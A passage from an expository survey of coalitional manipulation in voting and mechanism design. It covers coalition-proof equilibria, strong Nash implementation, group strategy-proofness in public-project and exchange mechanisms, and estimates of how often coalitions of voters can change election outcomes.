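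Under this test the pact to elect nobody is credible, so a quota of two among three voters is not immune. Peleg and Sudhölter give an example in which voters gain by jointly electing everyone instead. Each of three voters likes a different candidate, gains 4 if that candidate wins, and loses 1 if one of the other two wins and 2 if the other does. Honest votes elect nobody. If all three voters vote for everyone, each gets 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, and no voter can keep a candidate out alone.

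Barberà and colleagues prove that, with more than three voters, only the quotas of one vote and unanimity are immune. The same is true with exactly three voters and at least three candidates, but with three voters and two candidates, every quota is immune.

A quota of one works because any profitable lie gives some member of the group a reason to leave. The group could add only winners whom nobody likes, so the lie must also remove someone who would have won under honest voting. That candidate has a supporter in the group who withheld a vote and can restore the candidate alone. Unanimity also works, because a profitable lie must elect a candidate whom some member dislikes, and that member can block the candidate alone. With quotas in between, a group can arrange its votes so that no single ballot changes the result, and then no single member has a reason to leave.

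Barberà and colleagues extend the result to medians on several questions. With more than three voters, such a rule is immune only if the designer's fixed votes all coincide on every question, with at most one exception. For a yes-or-no question such as whether to elect a candidate, the quota is one if all the fixed votes are "yes" and unanimity if they are all "no".

They also vary the definition of credibility. The same rules pass if defectors may only return to the truth instead of choosing any report. For strategy-proof rules, requiring that outsiders have no reason to change their reports also makes no difference. But if a credible lie must be a *strong* Nash equilibrium among the group's members, so that no subgroup can profitably leave together, all the quota and median rules pass, because fewer conspiracies count against them. In the club election, the pact is not credible under this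 definition because Gina and Hugo would gain by returning to honesty together.

The more realistic definition depends on how the conspirators communicate. If three people can arrange a pact, two of them can presumably arrange to betray the third, which favours the stricter test. If they must vote as soon as they agree, with no chance to talk in pairs, the single-member test seems more appropriate.

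Barberà and colleagues also question whether a designer should want to prevent every credible lie. The pact to elect nobody leaves all three voters better off than voting honestly would, and no one can tell from their identical ballots whom each of them likes.

### When honesty is a dominant strategy

Peleg proved in 1998 that almost all equilibria in dominant strategies are coalition-proof. This is easiest to see when honesty is *strictly* better than any lie, whatever the others report. Every member of a lying group would then gain by telling the truth instead, so the group could not sustain a joint lie.

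Strategy-proofness requires only that honesty be at least as good as lying. Mechanisms produce many ties because different reports often lead to the same outcome, and a coalition member who is indifferent has no reason to abandon the joint deviation. The result therefore does not establish whether a particular mechanism is coalition-proof. Peleg and Sudhölter note that Peleg's paper shows that pivotal mechanisms, which belong to the VCG family, are not coalition-proof.

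In the building project from the first section, for example, Dora and Emil's joint lie gets them the project for free, which is the best result either could get. Neither has a reason to break the agreement alone, and they have no reason to revise it together. VCG is therefore vulnerable even to self-enforcing joint lies.

### Who may respond to a deviation?

Under the recursive definition, only members of a deviating group may deviate further. Outsiders keep to their strategies even if the first deviation gives them a reason to change. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, shows what can go wrong with a three-player game that includes these outcomes:

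| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 deviate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 3 responds | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The original agreement is not coalition-proof, because players 1 and 2 can deviate together and neither would then want to change again. But player 3 would then want to change too, which would leave player 1 with a payoff of 1 instead of the original 2, so a player 1 who looks ahead would refuse to deviate.

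This objection also applies to the club election, where honest voting is coalition-proof only because Iris cannot react when Gina and Hugo break the pact. If she learned that they had returned to their honest ballots, she could do the same and raise her payoff from −3 to −1. That would elect all three candidates again and leave Gina and Hugo with −1 as well. If Gina and Hugo expected this response, they might prefer to keep the pact and get 0.

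The definition also assumes that players are somewhat short-sighted, a criticism that Xue credits to Michael Chwe. In Chwe's example, two players who get 2 each could deviate together and get 3 each. Player 1 would then want to make another move, which would raise both payoffs to 4. The recursive definition rules out the joint deviation because of this further move, even though player 2 would welcome the move.

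Some members of a deviating group might approach outsiders who do not know what the group has already agreed. Xue describes a proposal by Chakravorti and Kahn that allows for this. Under it, the outsiders protect themselves by joining only if any action of the new group that would hurt one of them would also hurt one of the people who approached them.

Xue's alternative is a public negotiation in which any group may object to any proposal. Players look ahead and object only if they will gain from the final agreement, which must be a Nash equilibrium. In the three-player game above, the original agreement survives this negotiation.

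### Lies that a group can recognise

A group must also notice that it can gain. Dora and Emil, for instance, need some idea of how large Felix's loss is. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies the joint lies that a group can recognise as profitable without knowing how anyone else will vote. In the paper's model, the members know one another's preferences and the *option set* for every set of ballots they could cast together, which is all the outcomes that the outsiders' votes could still produce.

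Let T be the option set of the group's honest ballots and F the option set of a joint lie. The lie is an *obvious group manipulation* if at least one of these conditions holds:

- T contains an outcome that every member ranks below everything in F.
- F contains an outcome that every member ranks above everything in T.

Gina and Hugo's deal to vote only for B satisfies the first condition. If they vote honestly, B wins, and whether A and C also win depends on Iris's ballot. All three may win, which gives Gina and Hugo −1 each. If they both vote only for B, only B wins, whatever Iris does, and they get 1 each. The deal is therefore obvious, but it may not hold, because Gina would be tempted to break it if she expected Iris to vote for A.

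With at least three alternatives, Arribillaga and colleagues prove that a lie is obvious by this definition exactly when it can benefit the whole group under every rule with the same option sets. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, independently introduced the same notion for markets in which people exchange houses. They show that group strategy-proofness rules out obvious group manipulations, but that individual strategy-proofness neither rules them out nor follows from their absence.

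Counting only obvious lies generally does not allow many more voting rules to pass when voters may rank three or more alternatives in any order. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, among rules that use only each voter's favourite, such as plurality voting, only dictatorships pass.

Rules that use full rankings do little better if they satisfy the *majority criterion*, which requires them to elect any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. If a wins, the second and third voters both prefer c and can guarantee its election by both ranking it first. Because a could win under their honest ballots, this manipulation is obvious. If b or c wins, another pair can do the same. Arribillaga and colleagues extend this argument to all elections with at least three voters and three alternatives, except those with exactly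 four voters and three alternatives.

In that exceptional case, a rule that gives 1 point for a first place, t points for a second and none for a third leaves no group an obvious manipulation exactly when t is at least 1/2 and less than 2/3. The Borda count meets this condition because its t is 1/2.

Under the majority criterion, no group with fewer than half of the voters has an obvious manipulation. With an odd number of voters, the smallest group that has one is a bare majority. Other rules can protect against larger groups by giving one voter more power. If a designated voter decides unless all the others agree on a different alternative, only groups of all the voters or all but one can have an obvious manipulation.

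With two alternatives, a rule can leave groups no obvious manipulation without being strategy-proof. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, choose between x and y, and x wins if an odd number of them vote for it. Any one voter outside a group can reverse the result, so no group short of the whole electorate can guarantee either outcome, and none has an obvious manipulation. But a voter who knows all the other ballots can always decide the outcome, and will sometimes have to lie to get the one they prefer.

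For club elections with n voters and a quota of q for every candidate, the rule protects against obvious manipulations by groups of up to q − 1 or n − q members, whichever is smaller. With nine voters, a quota of five protects against groups of up to four, while quotas of one and nine do not protect even against a single voter. This reverses the ranking under immunity to credible deviations, where only quotas of one and n passed. The difference comes partly from the preferences each result allows. Barberà and colleagues assume separable preferences, under which no single voter can gain by lying. Arribillaga and colleagues also allow a voter to want A and B together but dread getting A alone. Under unanimity, an honest vote for both could elect A alone, and the voter can rule that out by voting for nobody.

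## What can a designer achieve when groups choose the equilibrium?

A strategy-proof mechanism can still have equilibria that lead to the wrong outcome. In the median vote on the bus stop, the neighbours' favourite spots are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. If all of them report 90, the stop goes to 90, and nobody can move it alone because four votes for 90 would remain. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, even though truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. They do not form a strong Nash equilibrium, because the neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 would all gain by reporting truthfully together, which would move the stop to 40.

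*Implementation theory* studies how to design games without such unwanted equilibria. The designer starts from a *goal*, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each profile of preferences. A game *implements* the goal if, at every profile, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the acceptable ones. Participants may send any message the game allows, true or not. In the classic version, they know one another's preferences but the designer does not.

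Groups can upset an equilibrium that the designer wants, but they can also break up one that the designer does not want.

### Goals that survive strong Nash equilibrium

Maskin (1998) proved in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* that, with at least three participants, a designer can achieve a goal in ordinary Nash equilibrium if the goal meets two conditions. The first, Maskin monotonicity, requires an acceptable outcome to stay acceptable if rankings change only in its favour. The second, *no veto power*, requires an outcome to be acceptable if all participants, or all but one, rank it first.

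Maskin showed in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (working paper 1978, published 1979) that strong Nash equilibrium is much more demanding. Monotonicity remains necessary. If no group can improve on an outcome, and rankings then change only in that outcome's favour, still no group can improve on it, so it must still satisfy the goal. Every equilibrium outcome must also be Pareto optimal among the outcomes the game can produce, meaning that none of the others is strictly better for everyone, because otherwise all the participants would switch together.

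The no-veto-power condition now becomes an obstacle. Maskin proved that if there are at least three alternatives and people may hold any preferences, no game can implement a goal that satisfies this condition in strong equilibrium. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and a strong equilibrium gives a. The second and third voters both prefer c, so the first voter's strategy must prevent them from obtaining it, whatever they do. Now suppose instead that the first voter ranks c last and the other two rank it first. No veto power makes c acceptable, so some strong equilibrium must produce it. But the first voter could switch to the blocking strategy and get something better, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The same argument applies if the original equilibrium gives b or c, and Maskin extends it to larger electorates by merging groups of voters into single players.

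A designer can implement the goal of accepting every Pareto optimal outcome when participants act alone, but not when they can form groups. The goal satisfies both conditions for implementation in Nash equilibrium. In particular, if even one person ranks an outcome first, no other outcome can be strictly better for everyone, so it is Pareto optimal.

The theorem does not apply with two alternatives, and groups can even help the designer. If three voters all prefer b but all vote for a, no single voter can change the result of a majority vote. Any two of them can, so these votes are not a strong equilibrium. Maskin shows that the majority vote implements majority rule in strong Nash equilibrium when voters are never indifferent.

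A goal with three or more alternatives can be implemented in strong equilibrium if it gives everyone a veto. Suppose the designer accepts exactly those Pareto optimal outcomes that nobody finds worse than the status quo. In Maskin's game, each participant names an alternative. If all name the same one, it wins, and otherwise the status quo stays. Agreement on an acceptable outcome is a strong equilibrium, because any group smaller than the whole can only restore the status quo, and no alternative is better for everyone. An unacceptable outcome cannot result from a strong equilibrium, because any one person can restore the status quo and everyone together can obtain any alternative.

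The designer cannot be more selective than this, for instance by picking only the fairest of these outcomes. Maskin proved that no other goal that protects everyone from falling below the status quo is implementable. The argument is short if nobody is ever indifferent. Suppose a goal leaves out an outcome a that is Pareto optimal and better for everyone than the status quo. Move the status quo up to just below a in every ranking. Each remaining alternative is worse than a for somebody, and is now also worse than the status quo for that person, so the goal cannot include it. The status quo is worse than a for everyone, which leaves only a, so the goal must include a. Moving the status quo back down does not lower a in anyone's ranking, so by monotonicity the goal should have included a from the start.

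Designers also have to redesign the games they use for Nash equilibrium. A standard construction lets a single dissenter object to an unwanted outcome. If several people dissent, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome, which prevents an equilibrium there when people act alone. But two people could agree to dissent and then choose an outcome they both prefer.

In *Implementation under strong equilibrium* (1991), Dutta and Sen found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for implementation in strong equilibrium. They used games like those for Nash implementation. Earlier authors had used *effectivity functions*, which list the outcomes each group can force. Any exact test must account for what every group could achieve against the others' equilibrium strategies, and ten participants can form 1,023 groups. In *A simple sufficient condition for strong implementation*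 (2013), Korpela objected that strong equilibrium still had no test as simple as Maskin's for Nash equilibrium.

Korpela's alternative, which Savva (2018) restates in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, is sufficient but not necessary. It requires a disastrous outcome, which everyone always ranks last and which is never acceptable under the goal, and it requires every acceptable outcome to be Pareto optimal. It also requires the *axiom of sufficient reason*. Suppose a is acceptable at one preference profile, and at a second profile each person ranks b at least as high as every outcome they ranked no higher than a at the first. The axiom then requires b to be acceptable at the second profile. Setting b equal to a gives Maskin monotonicity.

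Savva shows that a weaker condition can replace the axiom if everyone tells the truth when lying would bring no gain, and the designer knows this. When the task is to divide a cake, the designer can then implement the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the participants' gains.

### Why coalition-proofness is harder to characterise

A social choice rule need not be monotonic to be implementable in coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, mutual defection is coalition-proof because each player would break an agreement to cooperate.

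Suppose the payoff for defecting alone falls from 2 to 0.5. Mutual defection does not fall in either player's ranking, since both still prefer defecting alone to it and prefer it to cooperating alone. But neither player would now break an agreement to cooperate, because doing so would yield 0.5 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation therefore replaces mutual defection as the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

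Monotonicity compares each outcome only with the one that meets the goal. Coalition-proofness also depends on how members of a deviating group rank the other outcomes against each other, because those rankings determine whether some members would deviate again. An exact condition would have to account for these comparisons in every subgroup, and in the subgroups within each subgroup.

Coalition-proofness also complicates the *revelation principle*, which lets designers in many settings consider only mechanisms that ask people for their types. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, point out that the usual proof runs into difficulty when the designer allows for only a narrow range of beliefs. They restore the principle by requiring the mechanism to work for all beliefs.

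### Honest reports without bad equilibria

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) introduced *secure implementation*, which requires that honesty be a dominant strategy and that every Nash equilibrium give the right outcome. Some experimental evidence suggests that bad equilibria matter in practice. Cason and colleagues (2006) compared a strategy-proof rule that has bad equilibria with one that has none. Under the first rule, participants played their dominant strategies barely half the time and settled into bad equilibria. The second rule did considerably better.

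Few useful rules meet this standard. *Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation* (Bochet and Tumennasan, 2016) therefore considers participants who can talk beforehand. Its *coalitional secure implementation* requires that the right outcome arise from dominant strategies that also form a strong Nash equilibrium, and that every other strong Nash equilibrium give the same outcome. Under this definition, a group will deviate if at least one member gains and none loses.

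Jonas, Kate and Leo each own a house. Jonas likes Kate's house best, then his own. Kate likes Jonas's best, then Leo's, and Leo likes Kate's best. Under the *top trading cycles* rule, which carries out trades among owners who want one another's houses, Jonas and Kate swap if everyone reports honestly. Suppose instead that Jonas claims to prefer his own house and Kate claims to prefer Leo's. Then Kate and Leo swap, and Jonas keeps his house. If only Jonas or only Kate switches to an honest report, nothing changes, so this is a bad Nash equilibrium. If both switch, they each get their favourite house.

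Bochet and Tumennasan prove that this always happens when people strictly rank their own possible allotments and the rule is both strategy-proof and non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change another person's allotment without changing their own.

1. Let one liar return to the truth. Strategy-proofness ensures that this person does not lose. If the person gains, the lie was not an equilibrium. Otherwise the person's allotment is the same as before, and by non-bossiness so is everybody else's.
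2. If no liar gains alone, let two return together. Either one's return would have changed nothing, so we can treat the other as joining afterwards, and again neither loses. If both gain, the lie falls apart. If one of them does not, that person's allotment has stayed the same, and so has the whole outcome.
3. Continue with groups of three, four and so on. If no group ever gained, the outcome would still be unchanged when all the liars had returned to the truth. The lie would then have produced the right outcome after all.

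Because such a rule is also strongly group strategy-proof, truthful reporting is a strong equilibrium. For the same reason, when a group returns to truthful reporting, none of its subgroups can gain by deviating, so the result also holds for coalition-proof equilibrium.

The second-price auction is bossy and fails, since a bidder who doesn't value the painting most can win it in a strong Nash equilibrium. The painting is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben, but if Ben bids 20 and the others bid nothing, he wins it for free. Ann could outbid him only by paying 20, and no joint change would help her without hurting him.

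When people can be indifferent between allotments, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness no longer suffice. For mechanisms that ask people for their preferences, Bochet and Tumennasan replace these conditions with strong group strategy-proofness and a *group reversal property*, which requires that whenever the reports lead to the wrong outcome, some group can gain by changing its reports. Games that use other kinds of messages can implement some additional rules.

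In some settings, moving from a bad equilibrium to honest reports helps some people and harms no one. Suppose three people share 6 units of a good and would ideally like 1, 2 and 4. When there is too little to go round, the *uniform rule* gives each person the amount they report as ideal, up to a common cap. When there is too much, it raises low requests to a common floor. Honest reports lead to shares of 1, 2 and 3. If all three ask for 2, each gets 2, and no one can change the shares by changing only their own report. If the first and third then report honestly, both gain and the second still gets 2. Bochet and Tumennasan prove that, for a large family of such division rules, honesty is better in this sense than any bad Nash equilibrium.

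### Why decisions on public projects reduce to votes

The most restrictive result concerns public projects. Suppose ten residents are deciding whether to build a project that costs 4 per person, and each values it at 0, 3 or 10. The project is worth building if their values add up to at least 40, its total cost. Bierbrauer and Hellwig begin with a VCG mechanism in which each resident pays 4 if the project is built, plus any charge for being pivotal.

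Suppose seven residents value the project at 3 and three value it at 10. The total is 51, nobody is pivotal, and the project goes ahead, with each resident paying 4. The seven lose 1 each. If they all report 0, the reported total drops to 30, the project fails and nobody pays. All seven prefer this outcome, so none of them has a reason to break the agreement.

Groups can also reduce payments without changing the decision. If three residents value the project at 10, three at 3 and four at 0, the total of 39 is just too low for it to go ahead. The four who value it at 0 are each pivotal and pay 3. If one resident who values it at 3 reports 0 instead, the project still fails, but those four pay nothing, at no loss to the resident who lied.

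Bierbrauer and Hellwig ask which mechanisms rule out manipulation by both individuals and coalitions. They require a mechanism to treat everyone alike and to make honesty a coalition-proof equilibrium whatever the participants believe about one another, a condition called robustness. For individuals, robustness amounts to strategy-proofness. It matters because a designer who knew how people's values were related to their beliefs could otherwise use elaborate conditional payments to reach the efficient decision.

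The first step of their proof shows that everyone must pay the same. Suppose the project does not go ahead, and replace one resident's value by 0. The decision stays the same, and strategy-proofness implies that this resident's payment does too. If another resident's payment changed, it would be lower at one of the two profiles. When the other profile was true, the first resident could lie to lower the second's payment without raising their own. To prevent this, the mechanism must leave the second resident's payment unchanged as well. Repeating the replacement for each resident brings all values to 0 without changing any payment. Everyone is then identical and pays the same amount, so they must have paid that amount at the start. The same argument, with the highest possible value in place of 0, covers the case in which the project goes ahead.

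Call the common payment P¹ if the project goes ahead and P⁰ if it does not. A resident supports the project if they value it at more than P¹ − P⁰ and opposes it if they value it at less. (Assume that nobody's value equals the difference.)

The second step shows that the decision cannot depend on how much people care. Suppose two profiles have the same supporters and opponents but different intensities, and the project goes ahead only at the second. Consider a mixed profile with the opponents' values from the first and the supporters' values from the second. If the project fails at the mixed profile, the opponents could stop it at the second profile by reporting their values from the first. If it goes ahead, the supporters could get it built at the first profile by reporting their values from the second. Either way, a group whose members all want the same result can get it by lying, so a coalition-proof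 mechanism must make the same decision at both profiles. Because the mechanism treats everyone alike, the decision can depend only on the number of supporters, and adding supporters can never stop a project that would otherwise go ahead.

The mechanism is therefore a vote with a fixed threshold, and the converse holds under a mild restriction on beliefs. Supporters and opponents with different beliefs might both expect to gain from a joint lie, but the supporters would then do better by breaking the agreement and voting honestly.

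This can make the decision inefficient. If three residents value the project at 10, it is worth building only if at least four of the other seven value it at 3. With equal payments that just cover the cost, there are three supporters whether or not this holds, so the mechanism must make the same decision. If the designer knew that exactly three residents valued the project at 10, charging everyone 1.1 when the project fails would turn residents who value it at 3 into supporters. A threshold of seven would then give the efficient decision, but the town would waste 11 each time the project failed.

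Economists have long criticised voting for ignoring how strongly people feel. Bierbrauer and Hellwig consider this criticism irrelevant if the designer insists on their conditions, since no mechanism that meets those conditions can use the strength of preferences. The threshold need not be a majority, so a designer who expects supporters to care more than opponents can set it lower. Bierbrauer and Hellwig assume that group members cannot pay one another, and think that votes would probably no longer always be safe if members could.

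Hellwig's *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences* (2021) reaches a similar result for populations so large that no individual can affect the outcome. Every rule that treats people alike is then strategy-proof, even one that provides less of a public good when everybody wants more. Group strategy-proofness excludes rules like that last one. Under the remaining rules, people vote on whether to move up from each level to the next, with thresholds that never fall as the level rises. Many such votes could reveal almost everything about people's preferences, so Hellwig attributes the inefficiency to the need to prevent group manipulation rather than to a lack of information in the ballots.

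### When the designer knows who can talk

*Robust Coalitional Implementation* (Guo and Yannelis, 2020) studies participants who have private information and can form only the groups on a given list, called the *coalition pattern*. Members of a group pool their information, and the mechanism must work whatever people believe.

If the designer does not know the pattern, the task is harder than it would be without groups. In one example, two people each value a public good at 0, 0.5 or 1 per unit. The designer provides as many units as the sum of their reported values and charges each person half the square of their own report. Neither can gain by lying alone. But if both values are 0.5, each person gets a payoff of 0.375 when both report honestly and 0.5 when both report 1. This problem disappears if the only possible values are 0 and 1.

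Guo and Yannelis's mechanism lets participants who see a bad equilibrium blow the whistle and propose a different allocation. An earlier mechanism by Bergemann and Morris gave whistle-blowers so much freedom that a group could blow the whistle just to get something better than the honest outcome. Guo and Yannelis restrict the proposals to those that no group including the whistle-blower could use in this way. If several people blow the whistle, only the proposal from whoever comes first on a fixed list counts.

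A designer who knows the pattern can sometimes achieve more when groups can form. Suppose two partners each receive a private signal of 0 or 1, and each unit of a good is worth the sum of the two signals to each partner. They can have no units, 2 units at a price of 1 each, or 4 units at a price of 4 each. The table shows each partner's payoff.

| Sum of signals | No units | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
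| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The partners always agree on what is best, but they may be almost certain that exactly one signal is 1. If one always acts as though their signal were 0 and the other as though theirs were 1, they always get 2 units. Each is nearly sure that 2 units is best, so neither acts differently, even in the rare case where both signals are 1 and 4 units would be best. Guo and Yannelis prove that no mechanism can exclude such equilibria for all beliefs if the partners act separately. If the partners can compare signals and report together, asking for the signals is enough.

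## How often can a coalition of voters change an election?

In the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule is manipulable if a voter could gain by lying at even one preference profile, however unlikely. Manipulable rules can differ greatly in how often a group could gain by lying, so a large literature estimates that probability.

The answer depends on which coalitions count. A party with 500 disciplined members can redirect 500 votes. A broader definition also includes all the voters who prefer some other candidate to the winner, even if it would take 100,000 of them to elect that candidate. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) study both whether manipulation is logically possible and how many voters a coalition would have to recruit. Small coalitions rarely change the result in a large electorate, but under some voting rules a coalition of unlimited size could succeed in almost every close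 race.

### Random margins

Suppose a million voters each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates A and B. A's lead over B is then the sum of a million independent votes, each counted as +1 or −1. Each vote has a variance of 1 and the variances add up, so the lead has a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000. With n voters, the standard deviation is √n.

A group of voters may prefer B to A but favour a third candidate who has no chance of winning. If they all vote for B instead, they change the result whenever A's lead over B is smaller than the number of voters in the group.

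| Size of the group | Chance that it can change the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 3,000 | just under 50% |

A leads only half the time, so a group of 3,000, or 0.3% of the electorate, gets the result it wants in nearly every election. For groups much smaller than 1,000, the chance of changing the result is proportional to the group's size.

These figures depend on the coin being fair. If each voter chooses A with probability 51%, A's expected lead is 20,000, or 20 standard deviations, and 3,000 conspirators have practically no chance of changing the result.

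Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a general version for scoring rules, which award points for each place on a ballot. If a first place is worth s points, a candidate whose lead among the other voters exceeds s times the coalition's size is certain to win. When n people vote independently and none of them is too predictable, the gap between any two candidates varies by an amount of order √n. A coalition much smaller than √n can overturn only leads that are tiny compared with that variation, so its chance of changing the result tends to zero as the electorate grows.

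Procaccia and Rosenschein consider coalitions much larger than √n but still a negligible share of the electorate, and assume that all votes come from the same probability distribution. Such a coalition can almost always choose the winner when several candidates tie for the highest expected score, but if one candidate has the highest expected score, it can almost never prevent that candidate from winning.

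Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the threshold to rules under which each ballot adds several numbers to running totals and only the order of the totals determines the winner. This class includes nearly all common voting rules. They proved that a coalition of order nᵖ, with p below 1/2, succeeds with probability at most of order nᵖ/√n. Slinko, in *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?*, gives the same rate for a class of scoring rules.

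These results left open what happens when the coalition has c√n members for some constant c. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that the probability that the coalition can change the result rises smoothly from zero to nearly one as c grows. They assume that votes are drawn independently from one distribution in which every ranking is possible, and that every candidate has a real chance of winning, which excludes elections with a clear favourite. If c is large enough, even a coalition picked in advance can almost certainly elect any candidate it likes, under every rule that treats voters alike.

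The theorem's formula for c is very conservative. For a 90% chance with three candidates and uniformly random rankings, it gives a c of about 386, or a coalition of about 386,000 in an electorate of a million. In the coin-toss example, a c of 3 was enough. The theorem shows how the required coalition size grows with the electorate, but its formula is of little use for estimating that size in a particular election.

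### An exact rate and a worst case

Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, determined how fast the probability grows. Under many common rules, if voters' rankings are independent and uniformly random, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can profitably misreport is of order

min(B/√n, 1).

For a million voters, this means about 1 in 1,000 for a single voter, 1 in 100 for a coalition of ten and 1 in 10 for a coalition of a hundred. The formula reaches its cap of 1 for a coalition of about 1,000, the square root of a million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the formula omits a constant factor that depends on the rule and could be exponentially large in the number of candidates.

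The result also settled how often a single voter can manipulate scoring rules and instant-runoff voting. For most of these rules, the best earlier lower bound with n voters was of order 1/n⁶⁷. With a million voters, that is 1 in 10⁴⁰², so manipulation could still have been too rare to ever happen in practice.

Uniformly random rankings are unrealistic, so Xia also uses a *semi-random* model, which assumes the worst about part of the process:

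1. An imaginary adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a given set, so as to make manipulation as likely as possible.
2. Each voter's ranking is an independent random draw from the assigned distribution.
3. A second adversary sees the resulting votes and may alter a given fraction of them.

In an example with three candidates, the adversary can choose between distributions P and Q. Under P, the rankings 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-3-1 have a probability of 1/4 each and the other three have 1/12 each. Q swaps these two probabilities. If all voters had distribution P, candidate 1 would beat candidate 2 under the Borda count by an average of 1/6 of a point per voter. Among a million voters that is a lead of about 167,000 points, far too large for a small coalition to overturn. But the adversary can assign P to half the voters and Q to the rest. On average every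 ranking is then equally common, no candidate is the favourite, and a single voter's chance of changing the result is again of order 1/√n.

Xia proves that if nobody alters votes afterwards and every available distribution gives each ranking at least some minimum positive probability, the adversary can't raise the coalition's chance of changing the result above order B/√n. If no assignment of distributions to voters can produce an even race, that chance stays exponentially small at least until the coalition makes up a fixed share of the electorate.

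The guarantee fails once the second adversary can alter any fixed fraction of the votes. One per cent of a million ballots is 10,000, ten times the typical random margin in an even race. The adversary can use them to create a near tie, which a single manipulator can then decide. The probability of manipulation therefore no longer tends to zero as the electorate grows.

Making the least popular candidate win is harder. Under every scoring rule except *veto*, which elects the candidate with the fewest last-place votes, Xia finds that the probability of being able to do this is of order (B/√n)ᵐ⁻¹ with m candidates, once the coalition has some minimum size. All m candidates must nearly tie for it to work. For a coalition of 100 among a million voters, the chance is of order 1 in 100 with three candidates and 1 in 1,000 with four.

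Durand (2026) points out in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* that the formula min(B/√n, 1) is the same for many rules, so it cannot show which of them resists coalitions best. Differences between rules appear when a coalition may include everyone who would gain.

### Coalitions of any size

An election is *coalitionally manipulable* if some group of voters could vote dishonestly and elect a candidate they all prefer to the honest winner, while everyone else votes honestly. A voting rule's manipulation rate is the share of elections in which this is possible.

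When voters' rankings are uniformly random, a model known as *Impartial Culture*, the share of elections that a coalition can change tends to 100% under many rules as the electorate grows. For example, under plurality voting with three candidates, the winner gets only about a third of the votes, while about half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner. If they all vote for that rival, the winner loses.

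How often a coalition can change an election depends greatly on the probability model. Slinko reports limits in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* for a model that treats every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking as equally likely. With three candidates, the limits are 7/24 under plurality, 3/16 under the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories, and about 1/2 under the Borda count.

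*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) uses the *Perturbed Culture* model, which adds one favoured ranking to Impartial Culture. Each voter has the ranking 1-2-…-m with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. The parameter θ measures how concentrated opinion is, and any θ above zero makes candidate 1 the likely winner.

In a large electorate, candidate 1's share of first places under plurality is close to θ + (1 − θ)/m. Voters with the favoured ranking never prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1, but half of the others do, so the largest possible coalition for candidate 2 has a share of (1 − θ)/2. It can win if

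(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With four candidates, the critical value is 2/10 = 0.2. At that value, candidate 1 has 40% of the first places and the coalition has 40% of the votes.

The *two-round system* holds a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places. A coalition for candidate 2 must keep candidate 1 out of the runoff, because a majority prefers 1 to 2. It therefore has to split its votes so that both candidate 2 and some other candidate, say 3, overtake candidate 1. Candidate 2 needs a share of θ + (1 − θ)/m from the coalition. Candidate 3 needs (1 − θ)/(2m) less than that, since this share comes from honest voters outside it. The coalition has enough votes only if

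2[θ + (1 − θ)/m] − (1 − θ)/(2m) ≤ (1 − θ)/2, which simplifies to θ ≤ (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

With four candidates, the critical value is 1/17, or about 0.06. Candidate 1 then has 5/17 of the first places. The coalition has 8/17 of the votes, and it needs 5/17 for candidate 2 and 3/17 for candidate 3.

*Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next remaining choice. A coalition can elect candidate 2 only if candidate 1 is eliminated while candidate 2 remains. When k candidates remain, candidate 1's share of first places is about θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above the average of 1/k. The voters who make up this share all prefer 1 to 2, so none of them belong to the coalition, and candidate 1 stays above average and can't come last. This holds for any θ above zero, so the critical value is zero.

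| Candidates | Plurality | Two-round system | Instant-runoff voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |

As the electorate grows, the manipulation rate tends exponentially fast to 100% below the critical value and to zero above it. Mossel and colleagues found a smooth change because their coalitions were about as large as the random variation in the vote. Here the gap between the coalition's votes and the votes it needs is a fixed share of the electorate, so random variation of order √n soon becomes too small to close it.

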